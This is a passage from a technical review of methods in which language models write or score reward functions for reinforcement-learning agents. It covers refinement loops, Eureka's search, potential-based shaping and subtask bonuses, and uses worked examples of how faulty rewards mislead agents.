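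The experiment had little power to detect a benefit from refinement, so these results don't show that refinement is useless. On KeyCorridor with Opus 5, four of the ten runs improved and six didn't change. If refinement had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go up or down, and four changes would all go the same way with probability 2/16, or 0.125. Correcting for six tests multiplies this by six, to 0.75. The corrected p-value would have been the same even if all four runs had gone from 0% to 100%.

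Opus 5's results on DoorKey-8×8 show the same difficulty. The average of 91.1% and standard deviation of 28.1 points are consistent with nine first reward functions scoring near 100% and one near 11%. In that case, refinement can improve the average only by repairing that one function. As language models get better at writing a first version, measuring how much refinement helps will take many more runs.

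On KeyCorridor, Haiku's refined functions averaged slightly lower than its first ones, even though the model had seen three probe runs. The interval is wide, but a loop that rewrites nearly everything and never returns to an earlier version can easily lose a function that worked.

### Keeping the best function found so far

A small *population search* avoids that risk. Wang and colleagues had Haiku write two functions and gave each a probe run of 375 episodes. Haiku then wrote two revisions of the better function, using its training results but no warnings, and each revision also got a 375-episode probe run. A new agent then trained in full with the best of the four functions. In total, the search used four model calls and 4,500 episodes, the same as a full refinement run.

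The search scored 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8, compared with 94.6% for refinement with the same prompt. On KeyCorridor it scored 61.7%, compared with 46.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the search is better. But the search did at least as well without the warnings, so it's hard to argue that they are essential.

Unlike refinement, the search starts from two independent ideas, tests every function before using it, and can return to an earlier version, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. A refinement loop that kept the best function from its probe runs would help to separate their effects.

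### When the choice of function matters

Selecting or repairing reward functions can only help if some functions are better than others. Wang and colleagues estimated how much the choice of function matters from their experiment, which paired five functions with five seeds on each of four tasks.

The 25 results form a grid with one row per function and one column per seed. If three functions score 100% with every seed and the other two score 0%, the choice of function explains all the variation. If each function instead succeeds with three seeds and fails with two, the rows have equal averages and the choice of function explains none of the variation.

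For results between these extremes, the estimate is

variance due to the function = variance of the row averages − leftover variance / 5

The leftover variance is what remains after accounting for the average effect of each function and each seed. The formula subtracts a fifth of it because chance alone would produce about that much variance between averages of five runs. The same calculation on the columns gives the variance due to the seed.

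| Task | Function | Seed | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

The brackets contain 95% intervals. Only the DoorKey-8×8 estimate is precise enough to show firmly that most of the variation comes from the reward function. A simpler test by Wang and colleagues supports this conclusion. When they trained ten agents with the same function and different seeds, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With ten different functions and the same seed, the standard deviation was 47.5 points.

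This helps explain why both selection and refinement worked well on DoorKey-8×8. If a bad function fails with every seed, one probe run is usually enough to expose it. On KeyCorridor, half of the estimated variation is left over, which could mean that a function works with some seeds and fails with others. Relying on a single probe run may then lead to rejecting a good function or approving a bad one. The benefit of longer probe runs on KeyCorridor is consistent with this explanation.

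On Hopper, the function made little difference, so even a perfect repair would change little. Extra training nearly doubled the return of the agent trained without shaping, so it is probably a better use of computing time there than another rewrite.

The 96% applies to these five functions and would change with better ones. DeepSeek's first functions for DoorKey-8×8 differed by less than two points in full training, so there was hardly any variation to explain.

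### Eureka's search and its training summaries

In Eureka, Ma and colleagues combine selection and repair on a much larger scale. After each round, the system gives GPT-4 the best function and a summary of its training, and GPT-4 writes 16 variations. The search returns the best function from any round. They ran five searches per environment, evaluating up to 400 functions in total for each environment.

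Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are noisy because each candidate gets only one training run. Choosing the highest of 16 noisy scores tends to favour functions that scored well by luck. The researchers therefore trained five new agents with the final function and reported their average, so luck in the search doesn't inflate the published results.

The training summary, which Ma and colleagues call *reward reflection*, contains much more detail than the two numbers in Wang and colleagues' loop. The generated code has to return the value of each reward term separately. The summary lists these values at about ten points during training, along with the task score and the length of the episodes. It also includes advice on reading them. GPT-4 should rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop any term that hardly changes, and rescale any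 term that is much larger than the others.

In one search for a reward function that makes a humanoid robot run, the `track_reward` term was zero throughout training, so GPT-4 removed it and added a term for upright posture. In the next summary of training results, the posture term was between about 3.25 and 3.31 at every checkpoint, while the speed term rose from 1 to more than 200, so the total alone would have looked like steady progress. The best function in the following round scored 4.37 on the task, up from 3.79.

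A higher score doesn't prove that GPT-4 understood the summary, however. In another example, a robot hand had to turn an object to a target orientation. GPT-4 kept the existing reward for orientation and added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. The penalty for a speed v above 5 was

exp(−10 × (v − 5))

This formula is backwards because, above the speed limit, the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. At a speed of 5.1 the penalty is 0.37, which is more than the largest average orientation reward in the earlier summary, but at a speed of 6 it is only 0.00005. Yet the function's task score was 10.43, compared with 9.29 for the previous function. The penalty may have helped in a way nobody intended, or the training run may have been lucky.

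Ma and colleagues tested how much the summaries help by giving GPT-4 only the task score at each checkpoint. The average score on the nine Isaac Gym tasks, normalised against the human-written rewards, fell by 28.6%. It fell more for robots with more joints, whose reward functions usually have more terms that could be at fault. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a model needs more than overall performance numbers to repair a function well, although reflection adds details of the particular training run, while the fixed list describes faults in general.

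They also tested whether revising reward functions works better than writing more of them. One version of Eureka wrote 32 functions in a single round, with no revisions. Its best functions scored lower on both benchmarks than those from two normal rounds of 16. Ma and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary search is "indispensable" to Eureka's final performance. But the test covers only the first two of the five rounds, so it doesn't show how 80 functions written without revision would have compared with the full search.

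Eureka can also start from a reward function that a person wrote. Ma and colleagues tried this on several two-handed tasks, including some where the human function was poor. On every task, the result was better than both the human function and Eureka's usual search. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

A search that ranks reward functions by task score can't correct a fault in that score. For the running humanoid, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with comments from a person, and GPT-4 wrote one function per round. The final robot ran more slowly than the one from the automatic search, so its task score was lower (5.58 instead of 7.53), but 15 of 20 people who watched videos of both preferred it.

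### How much of its past attempts the model sees

Eureka's prompts include only the latest best function and its summary, because GPT-4 could process only a limited amount of text at once. The model can therefore repeat an idea that failed two rounds earlier. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) instead runs the whole search as a single conversation, so the code and results of the best functions from earlier rounds remain available as examples.

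Showing a model more of its earlier reward functions doesn't necessarily help if those functions are poor. Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* that showing a model mediocre code leads it to write more of the same. Their system shows the model the full code of a function only if the function's success rate is higher than the average of 16 independent first attempts. Otherwise, the model sees little more than which variables the function used, and has to try different ones.

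The system also keeps a table of every variable in the environment, with the number of times the model has used it and a score for its contribution to success. It divides a function's success rate equally among the function's variables, so if a function with three variables succeeds 60% of the time, each variable gets 0.2. The prompt encourages the model to choose variables with high scores and few uses.

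Dividing credit equally among a function's variables is a compact way to keep a record of 80 functions, but it can mislead. Suppose a function rewards the distance to a cup, the angle of the cup and the speed of the robot's thumb. If only the first two matter, thumb speed still gets a third of the credit. Its credit will fall behind theirs only if the model also tries the useful variables without it.

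In their comparison with Eureka, Heng and colleagues gave both systems the same version of GPT-4, five rounds of 16 functions, and the same 20 two-handed tasks and training settings. Their system also uses a second language model to rewrite the task description so that it agrees with the test for success, which could give it an advantage before the search begins. To check for this, they tested the earlier methods with the rewritten descriptions too. Wang and colleagues matched prompts for the same purpose.

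Another way to protect good reward functions is to rewrite them only when training shows signs of trouble. In *MIRA* (Zhang, Xu and Sun, 2025), an inner loop trains the agent together with a neural network that adjusts the reward to fit the task's sparse outcomes. An outer loop monitors training and, when it detects such signs, asks a language model for specific changes to the reward's structure. Zhang and colleagues report better final performance and faster learning than strong reward-design baselines on MuJoCo tasks. Wang and colleagues found no clear benefit from refinement on their two MuJoCo locomotion tasks, but their loop had no network adjusting the reward between rewrites. MIRA's improvement could therefore come from that network as well as from the language model's changes.

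## Restricting what the language model is allowed to write

After each round of refinement, the language model can write another faulty function, which only another training run can expose. A different approach restricts what the model writes. The model supplies one part of the reward, such as a score for each state, and fixed, human-written code computes the reward from it. This code limits how much damage the model's mistakes can do.

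### Turning the model's output into a potential

The mildest restriction lets the model write any Python function but treats the function's output as a potential, Φ. The agent gets the task reward plus the discounted change in Φ, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Zhang, Li and colleagues tried this in MiniGrid in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge* (2024). They told GPT-4 to name the potential function `compute_reward` because they thought the model would understand that name better.

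This restriction makes the forward-step reward in DoorKey harmless. When the agent receives 0.02 directly for every forward step, walking forever is better than finishing. If the 0.02 is used as a potential instead, with γ = 0.99, the agent gets 0.0198 for the first forward step and loses 0.0002 for each one after that, so walking forever earns a discounted total of zero.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two potentials that need no code from the model. For one, the model compared pairs of short recordings and a neural network learned a score from its preferences. For the other, the model suggested goals, and the potential measured how closely the agent's recent behaviour matched one of them. In rooms 20 to 30 squares wide, agents with any of the three potentials generally learned to reach a named object faster than agents using four existing exploration methods. Replacing GPT-4 with a weaker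 model reduced performance most for the version with code, and a small Llama 2 model couldn't write valid code. Agents using the other two versions did only slightly worse when trained on Llama 2's answers.

A potential can also come from a plan. Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, asked four models to plan single actions in small grid worlds. Their plans reached the goal in only two of the 12 combinations of model and environment, and shaping based on incomplete plans didn't help the agents.

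Plans made of subgoals worked better. Here the potential was the number of planned subgoals the agent had achieved. Even a plan with only one of the four or five subgoals helped agents learn faster in three larger games. (The formula that Bhambri and colleagues give for this case leaves out the discount factor. If they trained with it as written, an agent could reach a subgoal, stop there and keep the reward, so the guarantee wouldn't strictly apply.)

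### A score for every state the agent visits

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (August 2026) describes a framework in which the language model stays involved throughout training. The model first writes a plan of up to 12 subgoals. After each step, it reads a text description of the state and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal. Fixed code multiplies this rating by a constant c to get the potential, then adds the discounted change in potential to the task reward. The code moves to the next subgoal when a separate check confirms that the current one is complete.

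The framework comes with a proof that the best policies stay the same however wrong the scores are. In a numerical check on a problem with three states, the best policy stayed the same even with a potential 20 times as large as the biggest reward.

Two details of the framework weaken this guarantee. The first is that it doesn't set the potential of the final state to zero. In the check with a potential of 1 everywhere, the best return is 0.71, which is the original 0.9, minus 1 for the starting state, plus 0.81 left over from the final state. The leftover did no harm there because the problem has only one ending, but it could do harm in a task with a second ending, like the earlier example with the pit.

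The second is that the formula uses the same subgoal for both states in a step, so the rewards cancel within a subgoal but not between subgoals. In the 20-action DoorKey solution from the section on proximity, suppose that c is 1 and each score rises from 0 to 1 as the agent completes the subgoal. The agent then keeps about 0.94 for the key and 0.88 for opening the door, each more than the 0.80 it gets for finishing. Like other one-time bonuses, these rewards can change which route the agent prefers. If the plan is rewritten during the episode, the agent may also get new subgoals that are easy to complete. Scoring the new state by the new subgoal, and adding 1 for each completed subgoal, would restore the cancellation within a plan.

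The framework's designers expect three failures in practice. One is that the model gives numbers outside the allowed range, or no number at all. The code clips numbers to between 0 and 1, but the designers warn that the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the answers are faulty. Clipping alone shouldn't break the guarantee, since a clipped score is still a score for that state. An unreadable answer is a bigger problem, because the code has to substitute a value, and that value has to be the same each time the agent visits the state.

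The completion check can also fail to recognise any subgoal, as happened in a small trial on the 6×6 version of DoorKey. The check looked for phrases such as "unlock the door", but the model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again". Across three training runs, the agents never advanced past a first subgoal. They succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO. However, the intervals overlap, and training lasted only 30,000 steps, while PPO usually needs roughly 500,000 in this environment.

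The third expected failure is too many calls to the model. The framework can ask for a new plan whenever the agent takes too long over a subgoal, so an agent that is always stuck causes many more calls. Scoring takes about two calls per step, so a run of 30,000 steps would need about 60,000 calls, compared with about 30 for planning alone. The researchers therefore switched the shaping off in the trial, so the trial did not test whether the scores help an agent learn.

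### Learning the potential from pairs of images

Müller and Kudenko reduced the cost in their system of June 2026 by asking a vision-language model for occasional comparisons instead of constant scores. The model sees two camera images and a description of the goal, and answers which image is closer to the goal or that it has no preference. A small neural network then learns a score r for each image, such that

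probability of preferring image 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If two images' scores differ by 1, for example, the network predicts that the model will prefer the higher-scoring image 73% of the time. Fixed code maps the score to the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses the result as the potential, which is zero for states that end the episode. The network keeps learning during training, and after each update the system recalculates the shaping rewards of all stored steps to match the new scores.

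The experiments used seven simulated tasks for a robot arm, with five training runs per task. The vision-language models were small enough to run on one graphics card. To measure their accuracy, the researchers had them compare 10,000 pairs of images for each task. Always choosing the image in the same position in the pair would have been right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct comparisons | Learning compared with the sparse reward |
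|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on a stove burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster, and faster than with a human-written dense reward |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly faster |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly faster |

Accuracy of only 55% was still enough to help. Many of the errors came from a tendency to choose the second image. The model used for the last four tasks did so at least 80% of the time. The system shows the images in random order, so this tendency pulls the scores of different images closer together without favouring the wrong ones.

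The researchers also tested an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, which learns a score from the same kind of comparisons but uses the score itself as the agent's reward. Even with the task reward added, this reward interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. On the window and microwave tasks, it helped about as much as the potential did. This is fairly good evidence that rewarding the agent for changes in a score, rather than for the score itself, protects it from errors in the score.

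### An unchanged optimum and a dead end

The guarantee doesn't cover how long the agent takes to find the best policy. For example, a corridor might have the goal 10 squares to the right of the start and a dead end 5 squares to the left. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode. The potential wrongly rises by 0.1 per square towards the dead end, where it reaches 0.5, and is zero everywhere to the right of the start.

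With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks straight to the goal has a return of 0.91, with or without the shaping. An agent that walks left gets 0.099, 0.098, 0.097, 0.096 and 0.095 for its five steps, and then loses 0.005 for each step it waits at the end. If it waits forever, these losses exactly cancel the gains and its return is zero, so walking to the goal is still the best policy.

But an untrained agent has no information about the goal. Its first steps to the left earn a reward immediately and its steps to the right earn nothing, so it learns to go left more often. An agent that moves left and right with equal probability takes 200 moves on average to reach the goal, while one that moves left 60% of the time takes about 5,100. The shaping has made the search about 25 times longer, and a stronger preference for the left would make it longer still. The agent will eventually learn that waiting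 at the dead end reduces its total reward, but training may end first.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2003 theorem by Wiewiora that helps explain this. For Q-learning, adding the shaping has the same effect as raising the agent's starting estimates of the return in each state by Φ(s). The paper uses the theorem to argue that a good potential speeds up learning. By the same theorem, a bad potential gives the agent bad starting estimates, which it has to correct through experience.

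To test how much wrong comparisons slow an agent down, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model in the door task with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and trained 20 agents at each rate. When more than half the answers were wrong, the agents tended to do worse early in training than agents with only the sparse reward. Yet they still learned the task, even when every answer was wrong, and eventually outperformed the sparse-reward agents, perhaps because the shaping made them explore more. Learning became clearly more efficient once at least 60% of the answers were right. The door task must be easy enough for an agent to succeed by chance despite bad guidance, which may not be true of longer tasks.

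### Stages with a measure of progress for each

Zhang and colleagues ask GPT-4o to split a task into stages. The model writes code that identifies the agent's current stage and measures progress within it from 0 to 1. A potential function adds this progress to the number of completed stages. Fixed code rewards the agent with the discounted change in potential and a bonus for success. The agent also receives a short description of its current stage, such as "grasp object".

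The researchers tested the method on 15 simulated tasks for robot arms, with five training runs per task. It did better than the other methods on nearly all of them. The largest gains were in lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, where it succeeded almost every time and the other methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. The comparison with Text2Reward, one of those methods, isn't entirely even, because for seven tasks the researchers reused its published reward functions, which an older model wrote. Agents trained without the stage descriptions still did better than those trained with Text2Reward's functions, so the descriptions alone don't explain the advantage.

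In another test, the agents received the progress score itself at every step instead of the change in it. Their success rate rose at first and then fell, while their reward kept rising.

The paper's example of generated code, which GPT-4o wrote for a task in which a robot picks up an object and moves it to a goal, suggests how this can happen. The grasping stage begins once the gripper is within 30 cm of the object, and the code measures progress by the gripper's height, whether or not it holds anything. A robot with an empty gripper 25 cm above the object's starting height therefore scores 1.5. When the robot completes the task, the code sets the score to 1.0, although three stages are complete by then. If the robot received its score as a reward at every step, it would get more for holding up an empty gripper than for finishing the task. With the potential-based form, the robot gains at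 most 0.5 by raising the gripper and loses it by lowering the gripper.

The same code contains an error that the potential-based form doesn't make harmless during learning. In the stage where the robot carries the object to the goal, progress should be

1 − remaining distance / initial distance to the goal

GPT-4o instead divided by the distance the object has already moved. If the robot lifts the object 1 cm and the goal is 20 cm away, the progress is 1 − 20/1 = −19, and the potential drops from just over 1 to −17. The robot would get most of this back by carrying the object to the goal, so the best policy is unchanged. But an untrained robot receives a large penalty the first time it lifts the object, and it may learn to leave the object on the table. The paper includes this function only as an example, so the agents in the experiments may have trained with a better one.

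None of the experiments tests stages in the wrong order, but the probable effect can be worked out for DoorKey. Suppose the language model makes going to the door the first stage and doesn't account for the agent needing the key. If the potential is 1 − d/10, where d is the distance to the door, an agent standing at the door has a potential of 0.9. To pick up the key in the example room, it has to move six squares away from the door, where its potential is 0.4. The agent therefore loses about 0.5 in reward by fetching the key before it earns anything.

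So a wrong order brings back part of the proximity fault. Standing at the door can become a local optimum, as waiting by the wall did with the signed-change reward. But fetching the key is still the best policy, and the agent can't collect reward by waiting at the door, whereas it could with a nearness reward.

### Taking bonuses back after a success

ELLA, the BabyAI method from the section on proximity, uses a different restriction. The agent earns bonuses for completing subtasks, and fixed code subtracts those bonuses, adjusted for discounting, if the agent completes the whole task. Trained classifiers determine which subtasks are relevant and when the agent has completed one. A language model could replace both classifiers, although Mirchandani and colleagues didn't test this.

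Suppose an agent in DoorKey gets 0.1 for the key at step 6 and 0.1 for the door at step 13, and reaches the goal at step 20. The code subtracts

0.1 / γ¹⁴ + 0.1 / γ⁷ = 0.22

from the last reward, which falls from 0.97 to 0.75. The return is then 0.80, the same as without bonuses.

Subtracting the bonuses from failed episodes too would guarantee that the best policies stay the same, whatever the size of the bonus. But then an agent that fetched the key and failed would end up with the same return as one that did nothing, and the bonuses would do less to guide it. Mirchandani and colleagues therefore let failed episodes keep their bonuses and limit the size of each bonus:

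bonus < γᴴ × R / n

Here H is the length of the longest possible episode, R is the reward for succeeding on its last step, and n is the number of subtasks. Under this limit, even the slowest successful episode has a higher return than a failed episode that earns every bonus.

The limit can be strict. In DoorKey-8×8, H is 640 and R is 0.1, so with two subtasks each bonus has to be below 0.00008, which is probably too small to affect learning. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the task to relax the limit. For example, if a designer knows that a good agent needs at most 20 steps, the same formula allows a bonus of about 0.4.

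But with the relaxed limit, a slow success can have a lower return than a failure. Suppose the bonuses are 0.1 and an agent gets the key at step 60, opens the door at step 130 and reaches the goal at step 300. The code subtracts 1.67 from a success reward of 0.58, so the agent loses 1.09 by stepping onto the goal. The best policy is still to finish quickly, but an agent may learn from its first successes to avoid the goal.

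ELLA sped up learning in four of six BabyAI tasks, with three training runs per method. It made no difference in a task whose subtasks were about as hard as the task itself, and helped only marginally in one with more than a million possible instructions. ELLA also depended on recognising subtasks accurately. With 15,000 examples of each kind of subtask, the classifier that detects completed subtasks was right 99% of the time, and ELLA worked just as well with 2,000. With 100 examples, the classifier was right 66% of the time and the agents' learning broke down. A language model that often misjudged subtasks could cause the same problem, even though the code takes back the bonuses after every success.

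### What people still have to supply

These restrictions leave the model less to write, but people have to provide more of the rest.

| What the model supplies | What people supply |
|---|---|
| A score for the current subgoal | A program that describes each state in words, and a check for completed subgoals |
| Comparisons of images | A camera view that shows progress, and a clear description of the goal |
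| A plan of subgoals | A program that recognises each subgoal in a state, and sometimes one that rejects impossible steps |
| Stages and measures of progress | A list of the positions the code can use, with thresholds for being near an object and for success |
| A list of subtasks (in place of ELLA's relevance classifier) | Examples of completed and uncompleted subtasks |

Some of this help nearly solves the model's problem for it. Zhang and colleagues tell GPT-4o that a robot has typically grasped an object once the object is above its starting height, and that distance divided by initial distance is a typical measure of progress. Bhambri and colleagues use a program that identifies which actions are possible in every state. They acknowledge that an ordinary planning program could produce the plans for subgoals, but argue that language models can be useful in a wider range of tasks.

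Free-form code needs less preparation and can express more. A potential can't make an agent prefer one way of completing a task over another, because it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Suppose the potential is −0.1 while a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The robot loses 0.1 when it hits the obstacle and gets 0.1 back when it moves away, so it has almost no reason to avoid the collision. A free-form function can subtract 0.1 at every step of contact.

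The restricted forms therefore depend on a task reward that already describes what people want. If the task reward counts throwing a package to its target as success, as in the humanoid task from the section on detection, adding a potential can't make the robot learn to carry it. Running and hopping have no natural moment of success, so people would have to write a reward for speed or balance before a potential could help. If people care about how the robot moves, they can put penalties for collisions and excessive force in the task reward and let the language model write only the potential.
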